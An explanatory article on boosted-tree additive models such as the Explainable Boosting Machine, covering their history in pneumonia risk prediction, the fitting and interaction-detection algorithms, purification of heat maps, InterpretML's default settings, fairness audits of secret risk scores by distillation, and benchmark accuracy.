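# Boosted-tree additive models and their use in auditing black-box models for fairness

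## Additive models, boosted trees and opaque risk scores

A boosted-tree additive model predicts an outcome by adding up contributions from each feature of a case, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, and from a few pairs of features. Each feature's contribution can be drawn as a curve and each pair's as a heat map, so a doctor or an auditor can read the whole model and change any part that looks wrong. Researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft developed the method from 2012 onwards, and its best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine.

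In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and have hundreds or thousands of weights that mean little individually. The project instead used logistic regression, an older and simpler method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A readable model made of if-then rules had predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, a dangerous pattern that the networks had almost certainly learned too. The team knew several ways to repair that fault, but it could not look inside the networks for others. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and survived more often, a network might rate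 them as low risk and advise sending them home. Because the team could not check for such faults, it judged the networks too risky to use on real patients.

### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression predicts a number by giving each feature a fixed weight:

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The x's are the features, β₀ is a starting value, and every other β is the amount the prediction rises when its feature goes up by one. If the β for age is 0.02, ten more years add 0.2 to the prediction, whether the patient goes from 20 to 30 or from 80 to 90.

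A sum like this can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression therefore adds the terms on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum s can be converted to a valid probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of zero corresponds to an even chance.

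In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of the patients died, so the odds of death were 0.1086/0.8914, or about 0.122, and the log-odds were about −2.11. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to these data and shifted every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive contribution therefore raises the predicted log-odds above this baseline, and a negative one lowers them. An age of 86 contributes +0.35. If the patient's other contributions cancel out, the log-odds are about −2.11 + 0.35 = −1.76, which is a risk of about 15%. Under the same assumption, a patient under 50, whose age contributes roughly −0.27, has a risk of 8.5%.

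Because the model adds its terms in log-odds, the same +0.35 changes the risk by different amounts for different people. It raises a risk of 10.86% by about four percentage points and a risk of 50% by almost nine. In both cases, it multiplies the odds by 1.42.

### Replacing the weights with curves

A single fixed weight can only make predicted risk rise or fall across a feature's whole range. It can't capture the effect of body temperature in the pneumonia model, where risk is low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above it. The 1990s team worked around this by having medical experts divide each continuous feature into ranges (18–39, 40–54 and so on for age) and giving each range its own weight.

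The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani had offered a more general answer in the 1980s, the generalized additive model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected value of the outcome, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability of a yes. The link function g is a fixed conversion that turns a probability into log-odds and leaves the expected value unchanged when the outcome is an ordinary number. Each f is a curve, called a shape function in the research papers, that gives the contribution of one feature across all its values. The data determine the curve's shape. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

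To predict a patient's risk with such a model, one reads the height of each curve at the patient's value for that feature, adds the heights to β₀ and converts the total to a risk. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes each curve as a lookup table for this reason. Sorting the curve heights for one patient also shows which features raised or lowered that patient's predicted risk the most.

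### Trees, boosting and bagging

Statisticians have often drawn these curves with splines, which are smooth pieces of polynomial joined end to end. The boosted-tree version builds them from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a "leaf", and each leaf holds a predicted value. For example, a tree might first split on whether age is over 66 and, if so, on whether it is over 85. Its three leaves divide the age range into three intervals with one predicted value each, so its graph looks like a staircase with three steps. A single tree gives only a crude curve, but the sum of many can follow almost any shape, including a sudden jump that a spline would tend to smooth away.

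Boosting builds a sum of small trees one tree at a time. The first tree makes a rough prediction, the second fits the first tree's errors, the third fits the errors that remain after both, and so on. Boosting methods commonly add only a fraction of each tree's prediction, so that no single tree has much influence on the total.

Bagging addresses a different problem, which is that a model partly fits the noise in its particular training sample. It draws many random samples from the training data, fits a model to each and averages the results, which cancels much of the noise. The spread among those models also gives a rough margin of error for each curve. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging on the pneumonia data and drew the spread as error bars.

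In ordinary boosted trees and in random forests, which average many deep trees grown on resampled data, a single tree can mix features freely. In a boosted-tree additive model, each tree may use only one feature, or two in the case of a pairwise term. This restriction keeps the model readable. Ten thousand trees that use only age can be combined into a single graph of age, because each tree is a step function of age and the steps add up. In a deep tree that mixes features, the question about age may sit below questions about blood pressure and cancer, so the effect of age depends on the answers to those questions, and this dependence differs from tree to tree. Writing out the effect of age in full would take a separate curve for each combination of the other features' values. With 45 other features, that is about 35 trillion curves even if every feature is yes/no.

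Caruana thinks all medical models need this kind of inspection. In 2024 he told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data "has learned a half a dozen things which are wrong", meaning patterns that are true of the records but would mislead someone deciding on treatment. The number is his impression from long practice, and he gave no count to support it.

### How much accuracy was at stake

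For numeric predictions, the usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It gives the typical size of an error in the units of the predicted quantity. For yes/no outcomes, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

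On one of the project's two datasets, the 1990s neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on another 686. The outcome was death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for one of several emergencies. Part of the gap may be a quirk of the comparison, because logistic regression reached 0.829 with only 800 training patients and then fell to 0.774 with all 1,601. The team suspected that their procedure for choosing variables caused the drop. A rule-based system scored 0.851 on the same test, and the difference from the network's 0.863 was not statistically significant.

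The other dataset gives even less reason to think that readable models are much less accurate. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. It measured error as the share of patients who died among those a model had predicted would survive. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and logistic regression's was among the three lowest. The team estimated that statistically distinguishing the other models from logistic regression would have taken about 450,000 cases on average. When Caruana and colleagues used AUC to compare models on the same data, the network led logistic regression by about 0.02.

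So the project lost less by rejecting the networks than the story suggests, but the loss may still have mattered. The 2005 study argued that for a disease with about four million American cases a year, even a small improvement in prediction could substantially improve care and reduce costs.

### What the additive form gives up

A forest is unreadable because in it the effect of one feature can change with the value of another. Statisticians call this an interaction, and some interactions are real. Cancer, for example, raises the risk of dying from pneumonia most in the youngest patients. A sum of one-feature curves cannot express this, because it adds the same log-odds for cancer at age 20 as at age 90.

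The accuracy lost by using an additive model varies a lot with the data. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) predicted the strength of 1,030 concrete samples from their age and ingredients. Linear regression had an RMSE of 10.43, their best additive model 4.89 and a random forest 4.98, so the additive model did about as well as the forest, although another unrestricted method, Additive Groves, reached 4.25. On a letter-recognition task, where the question was whether a character came from the first half of the alphabet, the additive model was wrong 17.2% of the time and the random forest 6.2%. This is probably because the answer depends on how a letter's measurements combine, which one-feature curves leave out.

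A year later Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, restored some of this by adding a small number of pairwise terms, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each term depends on two features and can still be drawn, as a heat map with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution. The number of terms has to stay small, and the final pneumonia model keeps 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features. Each pair also makes the model a little harder to read, since seeing the full effect of age now requires looking at its curve and every heat map that includes age. The model still cannot represent interactions among three or more features.

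### Correlated features

A second limit is that when two features are correlated, a model can divide their effect between them in more than one way and predict equally well. Adding terms does not remove this limit. The pneumonia data are an extreme case, with ten yes/no features for particular diseases, such as asthma and cancer, and an eleventh that counts how many of the ten a patient has. Adding 0.1 per disease to the curve for the count and subtracting 0.1 from the effect of each disease changes all eleven graphs but none of the predictions.

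The fitting procedure determines which version of the curves appears. Nori and colleagues' procedure cycles through the features in very small steps, so that their order does not matter and correlated features share the contribution. This makes the result more stable, but each curve still describes a feature's association with the outcome given the other features in the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and refitting would change the curves of features correlated with it, and that reading any curve as causal is a mistake.

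### Opaque scores and distillation

A model may be called a "black box" because it is too complex to understand or because it is secret. The 1997 pneumonia study used the term in the first sense. It listed the black-box nature of neural networks as a weakness because it is hard to inspect what a trained network has learned, or to build medical expertise into it afterwards. The second sense applies to many of the risk scores that companies sell for use in criminal justice, lending and hiring. The companies often disclose neither the formula nor the data behind it, so even a very simple formula can be a black box to everyone outside the company. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

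Such scores raise questions of fairness, particularly about protected features, which are characteristics such as race or sex where unequal treatment is restricted by law or at least suspect. Anyone can look up what race contributes to a readable model that includes it, but when a score is secret, outsiders see only each person's final number.

Distillation can be used to study a secret risk score without access to the model that produces it. Engineers first used distillation to shrink models: they ran cases through a large, slow "teacher", recorded its outputs, and trained a small, fast "student" to reproduce them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to secret scores. The student, called the mimic model, is a boosted-tree additive model trained on the scores. It is compared with an outcome model, a second boosted-tree additive model trained on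 the actual outcomes for the same people. The method needs only a file of past cases with their features, scores and outcomes, which public bodies sometimes release. It shares both limits of the additive form. A secret score that relies on complicated interactions will be hard to imitate, and if the score does not use race but uses something that correlates with it, the mimic model may attribute part of the effect to race.

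### Dates and names

The 2012 study by Lou and colleagues compared ways of fitting additive models and found that boosting small bagged trees generally gave the best results. Its models had no pairwise terms; the 2013 paper added them and coined the name GA2M, for generalized additive model plus interactions. The 2015 medical case studies used the same name. Tan and colleagues called the models iGAMs when they used them for auditing in 2018.

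Microsoft introduced the name Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) in 2019 with InterpretML, a free software package. Nori and colleagues present EBM as a fast implementation of GA2M. They tested it at default settings on five datasets against a random forest, logistic regression and two popular boosted-tree packages. EBM had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on four of the datasets. On the fifth, credit-card fraud, its AUC of 0.975 was slightly below logistic regression's 0.979 and XGBoost's 0.981. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because two of the five datasets have fewer than 600 cases.

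InterpretML's documentation, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, defines the EBM as a "tree-based, cyclic gradient boosting Generalized Additive Model with automatic interaction detection". "Cyclic" means that training takes the features in turn, and "interaction detection" is the search for useful pairs of features. GA2M, iGAM and EBM are names for the same class of model, the boosted-tree additive model, and differ mainly in their software. EBM is the name in current use. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which proposes refinements to the method, describes the EBM as a leading example of a "glassbox" model, the usual term for a model that people can read directly.

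## Fitting the curves and the pairwise terms

Fitting an additive model means finding all its curves together, because each curve should account only for what the others leave unexplained. Boosting does this by making a small correction to one curve at a time. The pairwise terms are fitted afterwards, to the error that remains once the curves are finished.

### The fitting loop

This is the loop that Lou and colleagues published in 2012, with the binning they added a year later and the form of bagging that InterpretML uses:

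1. Sort each feature's values into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. From here on, only the bin numbers matter.
2. Set the starting value to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
3. Compute each case's residual, which is the actual outcome minus the current prediction. Fit a very small tree to the residuals, using the first feature alone.
4. Multiply the tree's values by a small step size, such as 0.04, and add the result to that feature's curve.
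5. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the second feature, then the third, until every feature has had a turn. This is one round.
6. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of rounds. After each one, measure the error on validation cases that the trees never use, and stop when that error no longer falls.
7. Run the whole procedure several times on different random samples of the data ("bags") and average the curves.
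8. Shift each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero, and add the amount removed to the starting value β₀.

Each feature's curve has only one number per bin, no matter how many trees the loop adds, so the software can discard the trees and keep a lookup table of those numbers.

Step 8 sets the height of each curve, which would otherwise be arbitrary because adding 5 to the whole of one curve and subtracting 5 from the whole of another changes no prediction.

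Steps 6 and 7 both guard against fitting noise. In 2012 Lou and colleagues held out each fifth of the training data in turn, counted the rounds until the validation error levelled off, and then refitted on all the data for the average number of rounds. InterpretML holds out 15% of the cases in each bag. Because the results are averaged across bags, slight overfitting in each one is acceptable.

The error bars from the spread among the bags are only a rule of thumb. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that nobody has worked out how the standard algorithm's curves behave as the data grow, so its error bars have no proven coverage. They propose a variant that keeps a running average of the trees instead of a sum. Under some technical assumptions, the variant's curves converge to a known limit, which gives a confidence interval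 for each curve without refitting the model many times.

### Four points by hand

This example uses four cases with two yes/no features, written as (x₁, x₂, y): (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 6). The step is 0.5, which is far larger than real software would use but keeps the arithmetic short.

The average outcome is 3, so the residuals start at −3, −1, +1 and +3. The first tree uses x₁. The two cases with x₁ = 0 have an average residual of −2, and the two with x₁ = 1 have an average of +2. Half of each average goes into the curve for x₁, which becomes −1 at 0 and +1 at 1. The residuals are now −2, 0, 0 and +2.

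Next comes x₂. The cases with x₂ = 0 are the first and the third, and their residuals of −2 and 0 average −1. The other two average +1. Again half goes in, so the curve for x₂ becomes −0.5 and +0.5. This completes the first round, and later rounds continue in the same way:

| After round | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Predictions for the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
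| 1 | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +0.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 / +1.5 | −0.75 / +0.75 | 0.75, 2.25, 3.75, 5.25 |
| 3 | −1.75 / +1.75 | −0.875 / +0.875 | 0.375, 2.125, 3.875, 5.625 |
| limit | −2 / +2 | −1 / +1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |

Each round halves the remaining gap. In the limit, the model reproduces all four outcomes exactly, and its curves correctly show that going from 0 to 1 adds 4 to the outcome for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

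For a yes/no outcome the loop is the same, but the curves add up to log-odds and the residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability p. Each leaf's value is the sum of its residuals divided by the sum of p(1−p), which converts an error in probability into an approximate correction in log-odds. For example, if a leaf holds 100 patients, each with a current predicted risk of 10%, and 15 of them died, the residuals add up to 15 − 10 = 5 and the p(1−p) terms to 9. The correction is 5/9, or about 0.56. The full correction would raise the predicted risk to 16.2%, slightly past the observed 15%. With a step of 0.015, the loop adds only 0.008 to the log-odds and recomputes the residuals in the next round.

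### Why small steps in turn share the credit

In the four-point example, small steps take more rounds than a step of 1, which would have given x₁ its full −2/+2 and then x₂ its full −1/+1 in a single round. Backfitting, the older statistical method for additive models, takes full steps. It discards a feature's curve and refits it from scratch to what the other curves leave unexplained.

Small steps matter when features overlap. Imagine that a dataset lists each patient's weight twice, in kilograms and in pounds, so that nothing in the data favours one way of dividing the effect over another. With step size ν, the first column takes a fraction ν of the effect and leaves 1−ν. The second column takes ν(1−ν), the first then takes ν(1−ν)², and so on. The first column's total share is

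ν + ν(1−ν)² + ν(1−ν)⁴ + … = 1/(2−ν)

With a step of 1, the column that comes first is assigned the whole effect. Its share falls to two thirds with a step of 0.5 and to 50.4% with a step of 0.015. Very small steps therefore make the order of the features almost irrelevant, and the two columns end up with nearly identical curves.

A best-first (or "greedy") algorithm always picks the feature that would reduce the error most, instead of taking turns. Suppose the outcome is +2 when a yes/no feature A is present and −2 when it is absent, with half the cases in each group, and that a second feature B agrees with A in 90% of the cases in each group. A tree on A always removes more of the remaining error than a tree on B, so the greedy algorithm picks A every time and B's curve stays flat. With turn-taking and very small steps, B's curve also picks up part of the effect. When the two curves together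 explain about 95% of the variance, A's curve is about ±1.30 and B's is about ±0.64.

If training continued, B's curve would slowly shrink back to zero, because A alone predicts perfectly. So the amount of sharing depends partly on when training stops, and B's curve can reflect only its correlation with A. The greedy version, by contrast, can completely ignore a feature if a stronger, correlated feature already carries its signal, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) explain in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*. This is a serious problem if the weaker feature is race.

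Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, InterpretML has combined turn-taking with greedy steps by default. According to the documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, its model for numeric outcomes, this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. The setting greedy_ratio is the number of greedy steps for each turn-taking step, and its default is 10. A developer explains on GitHub that a turn-taking round must visit every feature, while a greedy round can be any length. With 46 features, the default therefore means 46 turn-taking steps followed by about 460 greedy ones.

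Another setting, cyclic_progress, controls how many of the rounds that visit the features in turn change the model, while the rest only measure how much each feature would help. The default for cyclic_progress is now zero, so if the software works as the documentation describes, greedy steps do most of the fitting. The usual account of the EBM, in which small steps on each feature in turn spread credit over correlated features, describes the older default better than the current one. Anyone who needs that behaviour, as an auditor may, can set greedy_ratio to 0, which the developers say gives models similar to those of version 0.5.0 and earlier.

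### Finding the pairs that interact

If the last outcome in the example changes from 6 to 10, the average rises to 4, and the best curves are −3/+3 for x₁ and −2/+2 for x₂. Their predictions are −1, 3, 5 and 9, against actual outcomes of 0, 2, 4 and 10, so the residuals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. No further tree on a single feature can improve the fit, because the residuals average zero at each value of x₁ and of x₂. The remaining error is pure interaction, since the outcome is higher than the curves predict when the features are equal and lower when they differ.

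A model with 1,000 features has almost half a million possible pairs. In their 2013 paper, Lou and colleagues described a procedure that fits a term for every pair, keeps the best, refits the whole model and repeats until accuracy stops improving, but they rejected it as too slow. Their two-stage method first fits the one-feature curves and freezes them. It then ranks all the pairs on the residuals with a quick test called FAST and fits terms for the top K.

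FAST gives each pair the crudest possible interaction model. It cuts the range of each feature once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. If a quadrant holds n cases whose residuals add up to S, predicting the average lowers the sum of squared errors by exactly S²/n. The pair's score is therefore

S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ + S₃²/n₃ + S₄²/n₄

for the best choice of the two cuts. In the changed example each quadrant holds one case with a residual of +1 or −1, so the score is 4, which is the entire remaining squared error. With the original outcomes, the residuals are all zero and so is the score.

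The test is fast because it reads the data only once per pair of features, filling a grid with the sum of the residuals and the number of cases in each combination of bins. Running totals over the grid give the sum and count in the lower-left quadrant for every pair of cuts, and subtracting from the row and column totals gives those for the other three. With 8 bins per feature, there are 49 pairs of cuts to compare. The time for each pair of features is proportional to N + b², where N is the number of cases and b is the number of bins per feature.

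Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial cases with ten features, generated from a formula that contains 11 true interactions. FAST put ten of these interactions at the top of its list but ranked one false pair above the eleventh. Ranking all 45 pairs took less than a second, after about ten seconds to fit the curves. Two slower methods found all 11. One of them, Grove, compares a full model with a model that cannot use the pair being tested. A single run of Grove took almost a week.

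In simulations with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, many of them among more than two features, FAST needed at least a million cases to get an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one. About 8 bins worked best, since fewer can hide an interaction and more make it easier to mistake noise for one. The quadrants also limit what the test can detect. One cut on each feature captures all of the squared error if the residuals form a two-by-two checkerboard, as in the example. In a four-by-four checkerboard, positive and negative squares mostly cancel within each quadrant, so the best cuts capture only about 11% of the squared error.

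Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₂ and x₆ will also seem to interact, because FAST scores each pair separately. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95. They found that FAST can list the false pair, but that its weight fell quickly in the second stage, where it was fitted together with the true pair. They measure a term's weight by the standard deviation of its contribution over the data. In the four-case example, the weights are 3 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for the pair.

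The trees for the selected pairs need a special shape. An ordinary tree starts with the cut that helps most on its own, but once the curves are finished, no cut on a single feature helps, so the first cut would be random. Lou and colleagues instead try every first cut on one feature, find the best cut on the other feature separately for each side, and keep the best combination of three cuts. They then repeat the search with the two features swapped.

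### How many pairs to keep

No formula gives the right number of pairs, K. In 2013 Lou and colleagues chose K based on the computing power available and used up to 1,000 pairs. They found that surplus pairs did little harm, but a person can't read 1,000 heat maps. For the 2015 medical models, the team used cross-validation to choose K, keeping the pairs that improved predictions on held-out data, according to Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*.

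According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, which reproduces InterpretML's release notes, the software included no pairs by default until January 2021, then 10, and a release in June 2025 raised the number again. The tuning guide, InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, now lists the default as three times the number of features for yes/no outcomes and five times for numeric ones. For the pneumonia data, which has 46 features and a yes/no outcome, the default would produce 138 heat maps, one per pair, compared with 10 in the published model.

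So the current default favours accuracy over readability. The guide treats the number of pairs as mainly a question of readability and suggests starting with more than one wants, then dropping the least important. For numeric outcomes, it says accuracy is best with 25 to 50 times as many pairs as features, which is usually too many to interpret. Users can also choose the pairs themselves. InterpretML's notebook *Custom Interactions* shows how to do this and how to add three-feature terms, which it describes as typically unnecessary.

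### The same predictions from different pictures

A model with heat maps has an ambiguity that centring the curves does not remove, because any effect of a single feature can sit either in that feature's curve or in a heat map that includes the feature. The changed example has a model with an intercept, two curves and one heat map. All four of these versions predict 0, 2, 4 and 10:

| Version | Rise in the x₁ curve from 0 to 1 | Rise in the x₂ curve from 0 to 1 | Heat map |
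|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | +4 when both features are 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 | −4 when at least one feature is 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | +4 when only x₁ is 1, +8 when both are 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 | +1 when the features are equal, −1 when they differ |

A reader would think from version A that the two features reinforce each other, and from version B that they partly cancel out. Version C is the worst for an auditor. Its curve for x₁ is flat, so if x₁ is a protected feature, it seems to have no effect, when in fact its whole effect is in the heat map.

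*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for choosing among such versions. It defines a pure interaction as the part of the variation that no smaller set of features can explain, so anything a single feature can explain belongs in that feature's curve. The rule comes from the functional ANOVA, an established way of splitting a function into an average, one-feature effects, two-feature effects and so on. In practice, every row and every column of a heat map must average zero.

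The procedure that enforces the rule, purification, takes the average out of each row of the heat map and adds it to the curve of the row feature, then does the same with the columns. Take version A's heat map, with x₁ down the side and x₂ across the top:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 4 |

The rows average 0 and 2. Moving these averages into the x₁ curve leaves (0, 0) in the first row and (−2, +2) in the second. The columns now average −1 and +1, and moving these into the x₂ curve leaves a heat map of (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Centring the 0 and 2 added to the x₁ curve turns them into −1 and +1 and moves 1 into the intercept. The table has now been split into a mean of 1, main effects of −1/+1 for each feature, and a remainder of +1 where the features are equal and −1 where they differ. Adding the mean and main effects to version A's intercept of 3 and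 curves of −2/+2 and −1/+1 gives version D, with an intercept of 4 and curves of −3/+3 and −2/+2. These curves match those fitted in the first stage, before any pair was considered.

That agreement arises because Lou and colleagues' two-stage method fits the curves first, which leaves little one-feature effect for the heat maps to absorb. Lengerich and colleagues compared this method with ordinary boosted trees that have two levels of splits and no preference for single features. On data from intensive-care patients, purification hardly changed the two-stage model's curve for age but noticeably changed the boosted trees' curve. It also significantly changed the two-stage model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many pairs. Models with many heat maps therefore still need purification, even when they are fitted in two stages.

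The most vivid example in their paper is a model of California house prices. Before purification, the heat map of latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. High prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco had raised the values along each city's latitude and longitude, and these bands crossed at sea. After purification moved the one-feature effects into the curves, the heat map no longer showed high prices in the ocean.

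### Purification depends on the population

The row and column averages above weighted all four combinations equally. Real data contain them in unequal proportions, and these weights affect the result. In the changed example, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 4 when x₂ is 0 and 8 when x₂ is 1, and the purified curve shows the weighted average of the two. If the features are independent and a fraction p of the population has x₂ = 1, the curve rises by 4 + 4p. This is 4.4 when p is 10% and 7.6 when p is 90%, even though the model and its predictions are the same in both cases.

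Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting all combinations equally, weighting them by their frequency in the training data, and mixing the two. They argue that the weights should follow the true distribution of cases, but note that it is rarely known. When they trained models to imitate COMPAS, the strength of several effects varied considerably with the choice of weights. Anyone reporting that "this feature adds 0.3" therefore needs to name the population it averages over, and comparing two models fairly requires using the same population for both.

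When the weights are uneven, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the procedure has to be repeated. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly, and in their simulations the first pass moved almost all of the misplaced effect. They also found that purified curves are sometimes more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the predictions, the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps, which suggests that those terms had fitted some noise.

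Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the outcome. If y = x₁x₂, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, but log y = log x₁ + log x₂ has no interaction. Likewise, if a risk model has no heat map for two features, their contributions add in log-odds but not necessarily in percentage points.

### Settings and what speaks for them

The guide lists the defaults below. Some of InterpretML's other pages still show older values, such as 16 bags and 25,000 rounds.

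| Setting | Default | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bins per feature for curves | 1,024 | Finer bins can follow sharper changes; going beyond 1,024 makes very little difference |
| Bins per feature for pairs | 64 | More bins take much longer to fit for very little gain |
| Leaves per tree, for curves | 2 | Suits smooth effects; 3 often works better with categories or sharp jumps |
| Step size | 0.015 for yes/no outcomes, 0.04 for numeric ones | Tests of the software favour smaller steps for yes/no outcomes |
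| Maximum rounds | 50,000 | A safety limit; validation error should stop training long before |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 100 | 200 gives a slightly better model but can take much longer |
| Bags | 14 | More bring no observable benefit; 8 are enough for many datasets |

Two of these settings differ from those in the early papers. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins in 2013, partly because a bin number then fits in one byte. In 2012 they also bagged inside the loop, averaging 100 trees at every step. InterpretML can do this too, but the option is off by default because the recommended 20 trees per step make fitting about 20 times slower. The package now begins with heavily restrained rounds, 75 for yes/no outcomes and 500 for numeric ones, which set the basic shape of each curve before the detailed fitting starts.

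Tuning these settings seems to affect speed more than accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reports a search over step size, bins, leaves, rounds, pairs and bags on census data, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The AUC stayed at 0.929, but the average fitting time fell from 240 seconds to 26. On heart disease data, the AUC fell slightly after tuning, from 0.887 to 0.886. The test covered only three datasets, but it agrees with the guide, which describes the likely gain in accuracy as modest.

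By default, InterpretML puts missing values in a separate bin with its own contribution, so the model can learn, for example, that patients without a certain blood test tend to be healthier. If the bin has few cases, this can lead to overfitting. Since January 2025, users have also been able to treat missing values as lower than all the others, treat them as higher than all the others, or let each tree send them to whichever leaf fits best. None of these options helps if someone has already filled the gaps with normal-looking values, as happens in hospital data.

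A lender might require that a higher income never lower an applicant's score. InterpretML can enforce such a monotonic constraint during fitting, but its developers recommend applying it afterwards, with a function that replaces the curve with the closest one that never falls (or never rises). This is because an algorithm prevented from lowering the income curve during fitting can produce much the same effect through a correlated feature, such as loan size, where the violation is harder to see. An unconstrained fit shows the dip, and the user can then decide whether to remove it. The function changes only that one curve, so to guarantee that the whole prediction never falls as income rises, the user must also exclude every pairwise term that includes income.

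## Choosing a fitting method and checking its curves

Boosting small trees is one way to fit an additive model. Splines, penalised step functions and logistic regression also produce a sum of curves. The choice of method affects both how well the model predicts and the shape of its curves, which can differ even when the predictions are equally good.

### Accuracy among additive models

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten datasets with yes/no outcomes, including the pneumonia data. None of the additive models had pairwise terms. The comparison also included two methods that can mix features freely, a random forest and XGBoost with trees three levels deep. These are the average AUCs for the main contenders:

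| Method | What it does | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, features in strict turn | 0.866 |
| Boosted stumps | XGBoost limited to one split per tree, best feature first | 0.866 |
| Splines | Smooth curves | 0.865 |
| Fused lasso | Flat stretches separated by jumps, with a penalty on each jump | 0.864 |
| Greedy EBM | An EBM that always picks the most useful feature next | 0.862 |
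| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | Can combine up to three features per tree | 0.866 |
| Random forest | Can combine any number of features | 0.855 |

The top four additive methods are within 0.002 of each other, and the best of them match the deeper XGBoost trees. The forest's average is misleading because almost two thirds of its gap with the EBM comes from one dataset, the COMPAS defendants, where the forest scored 0.674 and the EBM 0.743. On MIMIC-II, a set of 24,508 intensive-care records, the forest was clearly better, scoring 0.860 to the EBM's 0.834. No additive method scored above 0.835 there, while the deeper XGBoost trees reached 0.847, so interactions probably matter for those patients.

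### Where the EBM stands in 2026

Benchmarks have become much larger since 2021. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 methods on 51 datasets and rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players. Every dataset counts as a match between each pair of methods. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a gap of 100 points and 91% for 400. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000.

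| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 |

CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are all packages for ordinary boosted trees. "Ensembled" means that the final prediction blends several versions of the method with different settings. At default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost, which agrees with the 2021 results. Tuning adds 244 points to LightGBM's rating but only 34 to the EBM's. After tuning, LightGBM is expected to win 77% of its comparisons with the EBM.

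Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also compared each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than that of the tuned and ensembled EBM, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than that of linear models. Their error measure for yes/no outcomes is 1 minus the AUC, so for an EBM with an AUC of 0.85, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.87. Several of the benchmark's creators developed competing methods. None of them developed the EBM, but the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try.

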